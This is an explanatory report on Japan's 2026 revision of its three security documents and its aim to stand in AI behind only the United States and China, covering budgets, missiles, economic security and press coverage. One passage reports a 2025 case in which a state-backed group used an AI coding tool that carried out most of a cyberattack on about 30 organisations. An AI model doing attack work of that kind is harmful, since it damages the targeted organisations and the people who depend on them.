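# Japan's goal of ranking third in AI and the revision of its three security documents

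## What are Japan's three key security documents?

Japan's three key security documents are the National Security Strategy, the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. The first sets the whole government's aims for protecting the country, the second explains how Japan would defend itself, and the third lists the equipment, people and money for doing so. All three are statements of Cabinet policy, not laws. The National Security Council, a body of senior ministers under the prime minister, decided on the current versions on 16 December 2022, and the Cabinet approved them the same day, according to the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Strategic Documents of National Security and Defense*.

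The government is revising all three documents and hopes to finish on 18 December 2026, according to *日本拟年内修订“安保三文件”* (2026) from the Chinese state broadcaster's CCTV News. One planned addition concerns artificial intelligence. In August 2026, Japan's National Security Secretariat, which drafts the top document, proposed in *国家安全保障における「経済安全保障」の今後の方向性* (2026) that Japan should establish a position in AI behind only the United States and China. The 2022 documents contain no such aim.

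### How the documents fit together

The *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) ranks above the other two documents as the government's "supreme national security policy document". It guides policy on diplomacy, defence, economic security, technology, cyber security, the sea, space, intelligence, development aid and energy. It sets out national interests, threats, objectives and the means of reaching them, in that order. Those means draw on five kinds of national power: diplomatic, defence, economic, technological and intelligence.

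The Government of Japan's *National Defense Strategy* (2022) sets three defence objectives: to shape a region in which no country can change borders or control of territory by force, to deter attempts to do so, and, if deterrence fails, to defeat an invasion, with Japan taking the main responsibility. Japan would pursue them through its own forces, its alliance with the United States and cooperation with other friendly countries. The strategy also names the seven capabilities that Japan's military, the Self-Defense Forces, needs most, including long-range missiles, air and missile defence, unmanned vehicles, and enough ammunition and fuel for a long fight.

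The Government of Japan's *Defense Buildup Program* (2022) ranks lowest of the three and is closer to a procurement plan. It contains purchase quantities, research deadlines, the number and type of military units, and total spending for fiscal years 2023 to 2027, each of which begins in April. It also covers staffing, including the ministry's plan to have about 20,000 people in cyber work by around fiscal 2027 without increasing the total size of the forces.

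| Document | What it sets | Period | What came before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Strategy | Aims and guidance for the whole government | About ten years | The first National Security Strategy, 2013 |
| National Defense Strategy | Defence objectives and the ways and means of reaching them | About ten years | National Defense Program Guidelines, six versions from 1976 |
| Defense Buildup Program | Equipment, units, personnel and cost | Five years of spending, with a force structure for about ten years ahead | Medium-term defence programmes, from fiscal 1986 |

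### Following one aim through all three

Long-range missiles are an example of how an aim passes from one document to the next. In the National Security Strategy, the government argued that Japan could no longer rely on missile defence alone because neighbouring countries had developed hypersonic weapons, which are very fast and hard to intercept, and had practised saturation attacks, in which many missiles arrive at once. It concluded that Japan needed counterstrike capability, the ability to hit targets on an attacker's territory to prevent further launches. Japan would do this with stand-off missiles, which forces can fire from beyond the range of the enemy's weapons. The strategy does not specify missile types, quantities or delivery dates.

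Under the National Defense Strategy, Japan was to be able to operate stand-off missiles, including ones launched from the ground and from ships, by fiscal 2027. Within about ten years it was to add air-launched, gliding and hypersonic missiles. The government also intended the missiles to stop ships and landing forces from reaching Japan's territory, which stretches about 3,000 kilometres from end to end. Since Japanese factories would need time to expand production, Japan would buy foreign missiles first.

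The Defense Buildup Program names the weapons. The main Japanese one is an upgraded version of the Type-12 anti-ship missile. The ministry aimed to finish developing the ground-launched model by the end of fiscal 2025, the ship-launched model a year later and the air-launched model by the end of fiscal 2028. The procurement table lists eleven units of the ground-launched model. For the American Tomahawk cruise missile, and for the gliding and hypersonic missiles, the government published a dash instead of a quantity.

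*防衛力整備計画について* (2022), a breakdown by Japan's Ministry of Defense, lists about 5 trillion yen in new contracts for stand-off capability, compared with about 0.2 trillion in the previous five-year plan. The money still has to be included in each annual budget. In the fiscal 2026 budget, the fourth year of the program, the government put 973.3 billion yen of contracts towards stand-off capability, according to *令和８年度防衛関係予算のポイント* by the Finance Ministry official Baba (2025).

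### What the documents replaced

Japan's Cabinet approved the country's first national security strategy on 17 December 2013. It dealt mainly with diplomacy and defence. The 2022 version also gives guidance on economic security, technology, cyber security and intelligence. The Ministry of Defense's *国家安全保障戦略・国家防衛戦略・防衛力整備計画（主要なポイント）* (2023) shows this change in a chart of the old and new systems.

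The National Defense Strategy succeeded the National Defense Program Guidelines, which the government first issued in 1976 to describe how Japan should build, maintain and use its forces. The early guidelines aimed to keep Japan from becoming a power vacuum that would unsettle the region, rather than to counter any particular threat. The existence of a modest force was meant to deter attack. The government dropped that concept in 2010. By 2022 it was planning against the capabilities of possible opponents, because it reasoned that intentions are hard to judge from outside and can change suddenly.

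Five-year plans exist because weapons take a long time to arrive. An F-35A fighter takes five years from contract to delivery, and the air force must also build hangars and train pilots and mechanics, as Japan's Ministry of Defense explains in *防衛力整備計画の内容*. The defence agency of the time made internal estimates in 1978 and 1981, and the government as a whole adopted medium-term programmes from fiscal 1986. Before the 2022 reform, the guidelines set the size and structure of the forces, and the medium-term programme set purchases and a spending limit. The Defense Buildup Program now contains all of these.

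### What the government decided in December 2022

Counterstrike capability was the sharpest break with earlier policy. The government had held since 1956 that the constitution allowed Japan to hit missile bases if it had no other means of defence, but had chosen not to acquire weapons for the purpose. In 2022 it reversed that choice but kept the legal reasoning. Japan may use the capability only under the three conditions that already govern any use of force. In substance, there must be a grave threat to the country and no other adequate means of responding, and Japan must use only the minimum force necessary. It still may not strike before an armed attack has occurred.

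The government therefore maintains that Japan still has an exclusively defensive policy. CCTV News rejects this and says the new missiles are in fact an offensive capability. Part of the dispute arises because a missile that can reach a launch site after an attack can also reach it before one, so the limits on its use come from law and policy rather than the hardware.

The second large decision was to raise planned spending on the program to about 43 trillion yen over five years, from 27.5 trillion in the plan that began in fiscal 2019, as The Japan Times (2023) reported. Ordinary annual budgets were to supply about 40.5 trillion yen of this, with the yearly amount rising to 8.9 trillion in fiscal 2027. Faster work on military facilities accounted for another 1.6 trillion, and larger-than-expected budget surpluses for 0.9 trillion.

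The program's costs extend beyond the 43 trillion yen. Japan pays for large equipment in instalments, and the Ministry of Defense expected to sign 43.5 trillion yen of new contracts during the five years. About 27 trillion yen of this would fall due within the period and 16.5 trillion yen afterwards, so the next program would begin with those later payments already committed.

The government also pledged to bring spending to 2% of gross domestic product (GDP) in fiscal 2027. This target covers the defence ministry's budget as well as "complementary initiatives" by other ministries in research, public infrastructure such as ports and airports, cyber security and international cooperation. The government based the 2% on GDP in 2022, when it set the target, rather than on GDP in fiscal 2027.

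The alliance with the United States remained the "cornerstone" of security policy, and Japan kept its three non-nuclear principles, under which it does not possess or make nuclear weapons or allow them into the country. The government expected to follow both strategies for about a decade but allowed for revisions if the security environment changed significantly.

### Economic security, autonomy and indispensability

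The AI goal belongs to the economic security part of the planned strategy. In 2022, the government defined economic security as ensuring "national interests, such as peace, security, and economic prosperity" through economic measures. This definition was new in official policy. Yoshiyuki Sagara, a senior research fellow at the Asia Pacific Initiative, a Tokyo think tank, traces it largely to a December 2020 recommendation by the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP).

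Under this heading, the government said Japan should have self-reliance, advantage and indispensability. "Self-reliance" is the official English translation of *jiritsusei*, which is also translated as "autonomy". The strategy does not separately define any of the three terms, but their use is fairly clear from context. One of Japan's national objectives is "the self-reliance of its economic structure", together with advantages over other countries and "ultimately the indispensability of its technologies".

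Autonomy here means the ability to keep essential functions going when a foreign supply is cut. The strategy's measures for achieving it include reducing dependence on particular countries and securing supplies of critical goods. Japan is indispensable where other countries rely on a Japanese product or technology that they cannot easily replace, which gives them a reason not to cut Japan off. A country can have one without the other. For example, it might make a component that the whole world needs but import all the raw materials for it. The strategy sets no threshold for when dependence is "excessive" or when a technology has become indispensable.

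The main law in this field is the Economic Security Promotion Act, which the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed in May 2022. Its four main provisions let the government support the supply of critical goods, screen equipment before operators install it in essential infrastructure, fund research on advanced technologies, and keep sensitive patent applications secret. Sagara points out that neither the act nor the basic policy the Cabinet approved under it that September defines economic security. In the December strategy, the government promised to carry out the act and keep reviewing it, and the Diet has since amended it.

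The 2022 documents nonetheless gave economic security a limited role. Japan's National Security Secretariat describes it as one "method" among several for reaching security objectives, and the government now intends to change that status.

### What the 2022 documents contain on AI

The three documents contain very little about AI. Their official English translations mention it eleven times, once in the National Security Strategy and five times in each of the other two.

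The top document mentions AI only once, in a passage on intelligence. The government wanted analysts to combine information from all available sources with the help of "new technologies such as artificial intelligence". A separate passage on arms control commits Japan to international rule-making on lethal autonomous weapons but does not use the term AI.

One of the National Defense Strategy's five mentions of AI is about China, which the government saw as speeding up the development of unmanned forces that use AI. The other four are about Japan's own forces. Two of them concern unmanned vehicles, including the use of AI to control several at once, and two concern faster, more resilient command networks and the gathering and analysis of information.

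The five mentions of AI in the Defense Buildup Program are somewhat more practical. The ministry planned to use AI to collect and analyse public information automatically, as part of its response to disinformation. It also planned research on AI systems that would compare possible courses of action for a commander in a fast-moving battle. AI also appears in a list of technologies for early deployment, and twice in a table of targets, under those for quicker decisions and better analysis. The program has no separate budget line for AI.

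In its July 2024 policy on using AI, *防衛省ＡＩ活用推進基本方針* (2024), Japan's Ministry of Defense similarly listed unmanned equipment, command and intelligence, and decision support as the uses specified in the 2022 defence documents. It added that AI might help the forces cope with a shrinking population, a problem that the National Defense Strategy had raised without proposing AI as the answer.

All eleven mentions treat AI as a tool for soldiers and intelligence analysts. None concerns who builds AI models, where the computers that run them are located, or how Japan compares with other countries in AI. The economic security section of the 2022 strategy lists next-generation semiconductors and rare earths among what Japan must secure, but it does not mention AI.

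## What does the AI goal say, and where did it come from?

On 25 November 2026, the government showed an LDP meeting an outline of the economic security sections planned for the three documents, and the meeting broadly approved it. The outline included the aim of making Japan "a leading artificial intelligence nation after the United States and China", as the news agency Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

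The goal dates from at least August 2026, when the National Security Secretariat presented a slightly differently worded version to the expert panel that has advised the government on the revision since April. Several related ideas are older and come partly from the LDP.

### What the November outline contained

Jiji reported four points on AI:

- Japan would aim to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China.
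- It would rely less on other countries for AI.
- It would invest intensively in automated driving and in physical AI, which perceives and acts in the physical world through robots, vehicles and machines.
- It would seek a technological advantage that makes Japan indispensable to other countries.

The government's reason for including these points is that diplomacy and national defence will depend on economic and technological capabilities. On this view, AI belongs in a security strategy even where it has no military use, because a country with weak technology would have less influence in negotiations and fewer means of defending itself.

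Jiji did not report why the government chose automated driving and physical AI. The LDP had argued for both in *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (May 2026), a white paper by its subcommittee on AI and web3. Japan is strong in industrial robots and precision parts, and its factories employ many highly skilled workers. Robots learn from records of how machines and people move, so these factories could supply valuable training data. The data are scattered among companies in different formats, and firms worry that sharing them could break privacy and trade secret rules. Japan also lacks a strong foundation model for robots, meaning a large general model that companies can adapt to particular tasks.

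On automated driving, the party worried more about losing an industry Japan already has. Japanese carmakers make 25% of world vehicle sales, and cars make up about 16% of the country's exports. Newer driving systems use a single AI model to turn camera images into steering and braking commands. They do not need expensive three-dimensional maps, and they improve as they collect more driving data. A company that puts many cars on the road early can therefore keep extending its lead. The LDP listed Tesla of the United States, Wayve of Britain, and Momenta and Huawei of China among the leaders. Most Japanese systems still used separate modules and hand-written rules. The LDP warned that Japan could become locked in to foreign suppliers for the "brain" of its cars.

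### The August wording

The earlier version of the goal appears in the Secretariat's slides of 4 August 2026, under the last of five proposed directions for economic security, on AI and data. The Secretariat proposed that Japan should play a major role in creating a trusted AI ecosystem centred on the Indo-Pacific and establish a position in AI next after the United States and China. The Japanese phrase for this position is 米中に次ぐ立ち位置 (*bei-chū ni tsugu tachiichi*).

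Under the plan on the slide, the government would first identify the fields in which Japan can win, including foundation models for physical AI, and concentrate investment on them. It would seek autonomy and indispensability in the AI stack, the layers from power and chips to models and applications. Japan would also cooperate with like-minded countries on applications, models and data infrastructure, and would protect sensitive personal data.

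Another slide helps explain why the United States and China are the point of comparison. The Secretariat described both countries as seeking autonomy and advantage in every layer of the AI stack, not only in the most advanced models. Its charts showed that American services dominated among ordinary users, while American and Chinese open models, which developers can download and modify, were about level. For Japan, the slide describes a narrower effort to use the country's high-quality industrial data to become indispensable in applications, physical AI and AI for particular industries.

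The August slides do not mention automated driving, but the outline Jiji described in November does. The LDP had given the subject its own section in the May white paper, so the party may have pushed to include it. The government may also have added cars as a familiar example of physical AI.

Ichikawa, the head of the Secretariat, presented the slides to the expert panel on the date shown on them. The minutes, *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第３回）議事要旨* (2026), record that twelve experts attended and discussed AI at length, but they record no comment on the phrase about the United States and China.

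The closest remark came from a member not named in the minutes, who called Japan one of the few countries besides those two that could have digital sovereignty, or control over its own digital systems, across the whole AI stack. The member also argued that Japan must find its own way to become indispensable, because even allies might cut off supply. This argument fits poorly with the Secretariat's plan to strengthen each layer together with like-minded countries. Other members raised Japan's weaknesses. One said that the country should keep its ability to develop AI even if it was currently less competitive, and another said that Japanese investors, unlike those abroad, were too cautious to spend far ahead of demand.

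### Older ideas behind the goal

Autonomy and indispensability are the oldest parts of the plan. In *経済安全保障に関する産業・技術基盤強化の検討状況と今後の方向性* (2025), Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry traces its definitions of both to a 2020 LDP proposal. That proposal concerned the whole economy, and the government is now applying its ideas to AI.

In slides prepared for the panel in April 2026, *我が国を取り巻く安全保障環境の変化と「総合的な国力」の重要性* (2026), the Secretariat described an era in which economic and technological power determine diplomatic and defence power. It also listed rapid progress in AI among the changes that made a broader idea of national power necessary. Jiji reported nearly the same reasoning in November.

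The background to the Indo-Pacific part of the August sentence is Japan's updated policy for a free and open Indo-Pacific, which Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced in May 2026. The policy's first priority was an economic foundation for the age of AI and data, as panel member Kazuto Suzuki noted in a memo attached to the August minutes.

The LDP white paper, also from May, supplied much of the language about dependence. The party called for a shift from "sovereign AI", often understood as a home-built general model, to "AI Sovereignty", the term in its English edition, *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026). The party meant that Japan should decide which parts of the stack to control itself and which to obtain with partners, rather than try to make everything at home.

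The white paper also shows how the party described Japan's ambitions before August. Since 2023 its slogan had been to make Japan the most AI-friendly society in the world. That slogan is about conditions at home, such as how easily people can develop and use AI, whereas the new goal is about Japan's standing among other countries. The LDP also wrote that Japan could join the world's leading group (先頭集団) in using AI agents, arguing that a country with an ageing population, too few workers and worn-out infrastructure has the most to gain from automation. It acknowledged that Japan was still far behind other major countries in AI investment, adoption by companies and the number of skilled people.

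### Does the phrase mean third place?

The Japanese verb *tsugu* means to come next after something. When a list is ordered by a measurement, "next after" gives an exact rank. The LDP used it this way for semiconductor manufacturing equipment, where Japan's 28% share of the world market is "next after" that of the United States, which puts Japan second. By the same logic, a country next after both the United States and China is third, so "third" is not a mistranslation.

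The rest of the phrase is less exact. *Tachiichi* means the place where someone stands, and is looser than *jun'i*, the usual word for a rank. The government did use an ordinal number in the 2022 National Security Strategy, where it called Japan the world's third-largest economic power (世界第三位の経済大国), as quoted by the economy ministry official Nishikawa in *経済安全保障に関する官民連携アクション* (2025). That statement was easy to check because countries calculate the size of their economies in broadly the same way. There is no equivalent single figure for AI, and the Secretariat did not choose one.

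This leaves two reasonable readings. The stricter one is that Japan must come third in a ranking of all countries. The looser one is that Japan should be at the front of the countries behind the two leaders, perhaps alongside others and perhaps through strength in only part of AI. The August slides fit the looser reading better, since the Secretariat placed the goal next to a regional role and a plan to invest in selected fields. Even under that reading, Japan would fall short if any country other than the two leaders were clearly ahead of it.

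How hard the goal is also depends on the field. The LDP's figures already put Japan ahead of China in chip-making equipment, so Japan has more than met the goal there. The goal is much harder for AI models, since the Secretariat's charts show American and Chinese models far ahead in use.

### How press reports changed the wording

The Japanese newspaper Sankei reported on the draft shortly before the LDP meeting. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk published a Chinese-language account of that report on 24 November, *借鑒烏克蘭 日本安保三文書修訂將強調基礎建設「韌性」* (2026). It mentions AI sovereignty, the pursuit of autonomy and indispensability, and the idea that economic and technological strength determines diplomacy and defence, but not the comparison with the United States and China.

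That omission is weak evidence about the draft, because Newtalk's account is a translation and may have left out parts of the Sankei report. It also contains at least one plain error. It refers to a European "social hall" model where the original must have meant "whole-of-society", an approach in which government, companies and citizens all prepare for crises. The English words "whole" and "hall" are spelled the same way in Japanese. A day later, Jiji made the comparison its headline.

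Jiji's English version of the August wording changed "position" to "nation" and added the word "leading". It did not use the word "third", and its "after" is about as open to interpretation as the Japanese.

A Chinese version stayed closer to the August text. On 26 November, the financial news site Sina Finance carried a short item from the newspaper Global Times, *日本政府称要在AI领域确立“仅次于美国和中国的地位”* (2026). Its phrase 仅次于 means "next only to", which makes third place more explicit by ruling out any other country in between. The item also mentions a role for Japan in the Indo-Pacific, which Jiji's English report does not. This suggests that much of the August sentence survived into the November draft. However, the Chinese text describes a leading role (主导作用), while the Secretariat had written of a major one (主要な役割), so either the government or the newspaper strengthened the wording.

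Utusan Malaysia reported the third-place goal the same day in *Jepun sasar muncul kuasa besar AI global selepas AS dan China* (2026). The headline describes Japan as aiming to become a global AI power "after" the United States and China, while the summary beneath it puts Japan "in third place" behind them.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Japan's intended position in AI | Japan's role in the Indo-Pacific |
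|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August | The Secretariat | A position next after the United States and China | A major role in a trusted AI ecosystem |
| 24 November | Newtalk, from Sankei | No comparison with other countries | None mentioned in connection with AI |
| 25 November | Jiji | A leading AI nation after the United States and China | None mentioned |
| 26 November | Sina Finance, from Global Times | A position next only to the United States and China | A leading role |
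| 26 November | Utusan Malaysia | A global AI power in third place | None mentioned |

### No measure, deadline or budget

None of these versions includes a way to measure Japan's rank, a target date or a budget. The strategy usually covers ten years, which suggests a rough timeframe, but neither the Secretariat's slide nor the press reports link the goal to that period.

The LDP white paper contains a more testable target. It called for a government project that is developing foundation models for robots and physical AI, with 387.3 billion yen in the fiscal 2026 budget, to produce a base for AI agents by 2027. That base should match the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used score of overall AI performance. By 2029, the resulting AI should be able to carry out tasks in the physical world, including specialist work.

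In a paper attached to the minutes of the August panel meeting, Noriko Endo, a professor at Waseda University, proposed another kind of target, which would judge cloud services, AI, electricity and fuel by whether Japan could replace a supplier and how long the switch would take. Japan could measure this without comparing itself with other countries. A position "next after" two other countries depends on everyone else's progress as well as Japan's, so Japan could improve its AI considerably and still fall behind a country that improved faster.

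## Why is Japan revising the documents after only four years?

Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced the revision in October 2025, within days of taking office, saying that the security environment had changed since 2022. The government gave its detailed reasons over the following year, and some of them concern events that happened after she made the decision.

### The October 2025 decision

On 21 October 2025, the day she took office, Takaichi said at a press conference that she was willing to revise the documents, according to Adnkronos' *Takaichi to Stress Responsible, Active Fiscal Spending in Diet Speech* (2025). Three days later, in her *Policy Speech by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae to the 219th Session* (2025) of the Diet, she committed her government to beginning discussions with the aim of revising all three by the end of 2026. The only example she gave of what had changed since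 2022 was "the emergence of new ways of warfare".

In the same speech she brought the 2% spending target forward from fiscal 2027 to fiscal 2025, which had about five months left. The government met the target with a supplementary budget that raised defence and related spending to about 11 trillion yen.

Japan is revising its two 2022 strategies about six years early. They were meant to last about ten years, and the country's first National Security Strategy lasted nine. Japan is revising the Defense Buildup Program only about one year early, because the program's spending plan ends in March 2028 and Japan would have needed a new one by about the end of 2027 anyway. Japan's Ministry of Defense calculated in March 2026 that budgets up to fiscal 2026 would cover 81% of the program's planned contracts.

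### The government's account of the security environment

The government explained its reasons most fully in two sets of slides, one from the Ministry of Defense on 10 March 2026 and one from the Secretariat on 27 April.

Both emphasize Ukraine. When the Cabinet approved the 2022 documents, Russia's full-scale invasion was less than ten months old. It has since become a long war that uses up weapons faster than many countries can make them. The ministry noted that Ukraine was firing at least 2,000 artillery shells a day in early 2024, and that American and European factories had struggled to keep up. It concluded that Japan needs larger stockpiles, as well as factories that can expand production quickly.

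The ministry also drew a lesson from how quickly Ukraine updates its equipment. Ukrainian units can report a problem to a manufacturer within a day or two and receive updated equipment one or two weeks later. Japan's procurement system, by contrast, fixes specifications in advance and buys over long periods, as one member of the expert panel complained in April. The Secretariat added that Japan could not simply copy Ukraine, because Russia and Ukraine are land powers and Japan is a maritime one.

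On China, both sets of slides compare the two countries' forces over ten years:

| Modern equipment | China, 2015 | China, 2025 | Japan, 2015 | Japan, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter aircraft | 731 | 1,668 | 293 | 330 |
| Destroyers and frigates | 47 | 94 | 47 | 51 |
| Submarines | 42 | 55 | 17 | 22 |

The government already knew about the long trend in these figures in 2022, so the growth in China's missile stock since then better explains why it might revise the documents now. Using American estimates, the Secretariat put China's stock of ballistic missiles with a range of 1,000 to 3,000 kilometres at more than 500 in 2022 and 1,300 in 2025. Its number of nuclear warheads rose from more than 400 to 600 over the same period. In June 2025, Japan also confirmed for the first time that a Chinese aircraft carrier had operated east of Iwo Jima, far out in the Pacific.

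North Korea's military partnership with Russia is newer. The two countries signed a mutual defence treaty in June 2024, and North Korea sent Russia at least 100 ballistic missiles that year and more than 11,000 soldiers late in the year. The Secretariat worried that North Korea was improving its missiles by seeing how they performed in combat, and that Russia might give it nuclear and missile technology in return for its help. North Korea may also have expanded its missile factories to meet Russian demand, and it could use them to arm itself after the war. Russia has also continued joint naval voyages and bomber flights with China near Japan.

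The Secretariat was more cautious in describing American policy, writing that US priorities were changing and that the roles of allies would inevitably change as well. The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2025) more bluntly accuses past American leaders of letting allies "offload the cost of their defense onto the American people".

The crisis in the Middle East exposed a different kind of threat. In a memo attached to the minutes of the expert panel's first meeting, *総合的な国力から安全保障を考える有識者会議（第１回）議事要旨* (2026), panel member Kazuto Suzuki wrote that Iran had in effect closed the Strait of Hormuz, the sea passage out of the Persian Gulf. By holding the world economy hostage, Iran could push its opponents towards ceasefire talks even though it could not defeat them militarily. Japan is highly vulnerable to this tactic because it buys most of its crude oil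 from the Middle East. Finance Minister Satsuki Katayama told the same meeting that China had in effect stopped exporting oil since the crisis began, adding to the strain on Asian supplies.

The ministry also had a domestic reason, a shortage of personnel. The Self-Defense Forces had filled 75.6% of their posts in the lowest ranks at the end of fiscal 2022, but only 60.7% two years later. The ministry uses this drop to argue for more unmanned equipment and automation. It also projected, based on population decline, that the forces could shrink from about 220,000 people to about 130,000 by fiscal 2045, but called the projection mechanical because it leaves out the effect of recent pay rises and other reforms.

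### The six changes in the November framework

By November 2026, the government had grouped these reasons into six changes. They appear in a planned chapter of the National Security Strategy on fundamental changes in Japan's security environment, as Phoenix TV, a Hong Kong broadcaster, reported in *日本拟修订《国家安全保障战略》，框架方案曝光* (2026). The government presented the outline to an LDP defence meeting on 11 November. The six changes concern:

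- the free and open international order based on the rule of law, which the government sees as weakening
- AI and other new technologies
- new ways of fighting
- the weaponisation of the economy, meaning the use of trade, materials or services to force another country to change its policy
- the balance of power in the Indo-Pacific
- the nature of the state and society.

Phoenix TV linked the fourth item to China's tighter export controls on critical minerals. The last item is vague, but the panel's discussions suggest it concerns whether a country can keep its infrastructure, businesses and public information working through a long crisis, particularly as its population shrinks.

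The framework responds to the six changes with "comprehensive national power", an idea Takaichi has long promoted. It consists of the five kinds of power in the 2022 strategy plus human resources.

AI gained importance as the government developed its case for revision. In her October 2025 speech, Takaichi mentioned AI under economic growth, not in the section on diplomacy and security. She said that Japan should become the best country in the world for developing and using AI. In the Secretariat's April slides, rapid progress in AI was one of several examples of growing peacetime challenges. By November, technological change led by AI was one of the six main changes.

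### What the government says AI changes

According to the slides, one lesson of the war in Ukraine is that AI speeds up military decisions by combining data from drones, satellites and troops.

AI also lets attackers carry out cyberattacks with fewer skilled people and pursue more targets at once. The Secretariat cited a case that the American AI company Anthropic detected in September 2025, in which a group backed by the Chinese government used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did about 80–90% of the work itself.

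By the time the panel first met in April 2026, a stronger model had added to the concern. One member pointed to Anthropic's Mythos, which can find weaknesses in software, and said it was only a matter of time before other companies and countries had similar technology. Katayama said the government had just started a financial-sector version of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to Mythos so they can secure their software.

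A third concern is influence operations, in which a foreign government tries to shape public opinion, often with false information. The Secretariat cited generative AI as one reason to treat these operations as a security problem. It gave examples of false stories about Japan, including a claim in October 2025 that North Korea had sunk a Japanese destroyer, but it did not say whether AI had produced them. Japan also plans to use AI to collect, analyse and publish information, according to a CCTV News report carried by Qianlong, *日本政府计划将“集体韧性”写入安保战略 进一步恶化地区环境* (2026).

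These three concerns explain why Japan would want to use AI and defend itself against it but not, by themselves, why it should aim to rank third behind the United States and China, since a country can buy good cyber defences from abroad.

At the April meeting, Defence Minister Shinjiro Koizumi recalled that Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Indo-Pacific, had told a US Senate committee that whichever side adopted AI best would gain a major military advantage. Paparo estimated the American lead over China at only about six months. Koizumi said this made him wonder how far behind Japan was and gave him a renewed sense of crisis. Takaichi told the panel that advances in AI and quantum technology had become a decisive factor in security.

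Another participant argued that Japan could offer the world a "third option" beside the United States and China by deploying digital technologies with both civilian and military uses and by leading on international rules. The participant said this more than three months before the Secretariat presented the AI goal.

### What the government knew in October 2025

Several of the reasons predate Takaichi's announcement of the revision. The war in Ukraine had shown how much ammunition a long conflict uses and how quickly drone tactics change. North Korean troops had fought for Russia, and China's missile forces had grown well beyond their 2022 level. President Trump's return to office had made American policy less predictable.

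Other reasons came later. The White House published its strategy several weeks after the speech. The Hormuz crisis, the worry over Mythos and China's new export controls on Japan followed in 2026. These events may have strengthened the case for revision and shaped the draft, but they cannot have caused the original decision.

The Middle East is partly an exception. The Republic's *Japan’s new leader vows to further bolster defense buildup and spending*, an Associated Press report on the speech, gave the conflict there as one of Takaichi's reasons. But the official English translation of the speech does not mention it. There had been fighting in the region before October 2025, but the threat to oil supplies that the panel discussed came later.

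Takaichi set the deadline before the ministry and the expert panel worked out what should change. The ministry's explanation of the background to the revision begins with an extract from her speech, and its internal review body first met on the day she gave it.

Politics helps explain why the decision came so quickly. The LDP-led ruling coalition had lost its majority in both houses of the Diet, and Takaichi had just formed a new coalition with the Japan Innovation Party (Ishin). Adnkronos' *Takaichi Vows Fiscal Stimulus for Economic Growth in Policy Speech* (2025) described the speech as a shift towards more conservative security policies than those of her predecessor, Shigeru Ishiba. Trump was also about to visit Japan, and an early promise to spend more on defence was likely to help when she met him, although Takaichi did not give this as a reason.

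Yamazaki, reporting for Reuters, linked the faster defence spending to Takaichi's belief in "proactive" public spending to stimulate growth.

But the pressure for change began before Takaichi took office, so her arrival explains the speed of the decision better than the concerns behind it. In September 2025, while Ishiba was still prime minister, a separate government panel on strengthening Japan's defences recommended research into submarines that could launch long-range missiles and might use a new form of propulsion.

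The Japanese Communist Party gives a harsher explanation. Its newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, argued in the editorial *安保３文書の改定* (2026) that one aim of the revision was another large increase in military spending, when rising prices were already making life harder. The party opposes the whole build-up, so its objection is not mainly about timing. But the government does expect the revision to increase spending, and officials have thought carefully about how to present the cost.

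Some defence officials wanted to replace "new ways of fighting" with "new ways of defending", according to a Kyodo News report relayed in July 2026 by the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *日本政府就安保三文件提出“新型防御方式”概念* (2026). They thought "fighting" sounded aggressive and hoped the softer phrase would help the public accept higher costs, and perhaps higher taxes. A former defence minister called this playing with words, since troops would have to fight in a crisis. The November list of six changes still used "fighting".

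### Was an early revision justified?

In *持続的拒否と戦略縦深の新防衛戦略* (2026), Kakihara, Ogi, Inoue and colleagues at the Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, argue for revising early because the strategic conditions assumed in 2022 have changed greatly. China is building about 120 of its most advanced J-20 fighters a year, which adds as many aircraft every three years as Japan has in its whole fighter force. The United States used large numbers of precision weapons against Iran, which raised doubts about how long it could sustain another war.

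The researchers also conducted eight anonymous interviews with former senior officials who had worked on the 2022 documents. Some said the government had written the texts too early in the Ukraine war to absorb its lessons, including the need to prepare for a long conflict and to use AI. Another view was that AI should have been a priority of its own instead of coming under command and intelligence, as it did in the National Defense Strategy. These first-hand accounts are useful evidence, although such a small group may not represent everyone involved.

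Kakihara and colleagues consider the 2022 aims appropriate but ambitious. They think the problem was that Japan's military units, industry and research system were not equipped to achieve them. New documents would not fix this unless the government paid more attention to carrying them out.

The government has given mixed accounts of its progress. In March 2026, the ministry reported that the current program was broadly on schedule and that some long-range missiles were arriving a year early. In November, officials told the LDP that work on counterstrike capability had "only just begun", according to Shimbun Akahata's report *安保３文書 概要判明* (2026). Both statements can be true, since the 2022 plan provided for only a small number of missile units. But they suggest that the government now wants more than it planned in 2022, not just faster completion of the same work.

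The Japan Institute of International Affairs, another Tokyo think tank, sees less of a break with 2022. In its final report *インド太平洋における伝統的安全保障* (2026), it argues that the earlier documents had already identified Japan's long-term risks and that the government was acting on them. Since then, Russia has moved closer to China and North Korea, Taiwan's politics have become less stable, and, above all, uncertainty about the United States has grown.

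The institute describes two ways American protection could weaken. The United States might run short of forces and weapons because of commitments elsewhere, and allies could partly make up for the shortage by spending more on their own defence. Alternatively, American leaders might decide that defending allies in Asia was no longer a vital interest. Higher Japanese spending would help much less in that case, because the causes lie in American politics.

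To show what could go wrong, the institute describes a scenario in which China cuts off access to Taiwan without starting a full-scale war, the United States decides not to intervene, and Taiwan eventually accepts talks on China's terms. The institute does not claim that this is likely. It advises Japan to make itself indispensable to its neighbours and the United States through trade, shared semiconductor supply chains and military cooperation. In the institute's view, this would protect Japan against abandonment by an ally as well as pressure from a rival.

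## How does the draft change the place of economic security?

The government plans to turn economic security from one method of reaching Japan's security aims into a foundation for all of them. On this view, a shortage of rare earths or factory capacity is a security weakness in itself, because diplomats and the armed forces depend on the economy.

### From a method to a foundation

In its August slides, the Secretariat presented national power as the means in the 2022 strategy, security objectives as the ends, and economic security policy as one way of using that power to achieve those objectives. The strategy covers energy and food supplies under a different heading.

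According to Newtalk's account of the Sankei report, the government would call economic security the fundamental base of national security and define it as efforts that support deterrence, crisis response and resilience across society. The 2022 definition covered any economic measures the government took to protect national interests, whereas the new one focuses on those three results.

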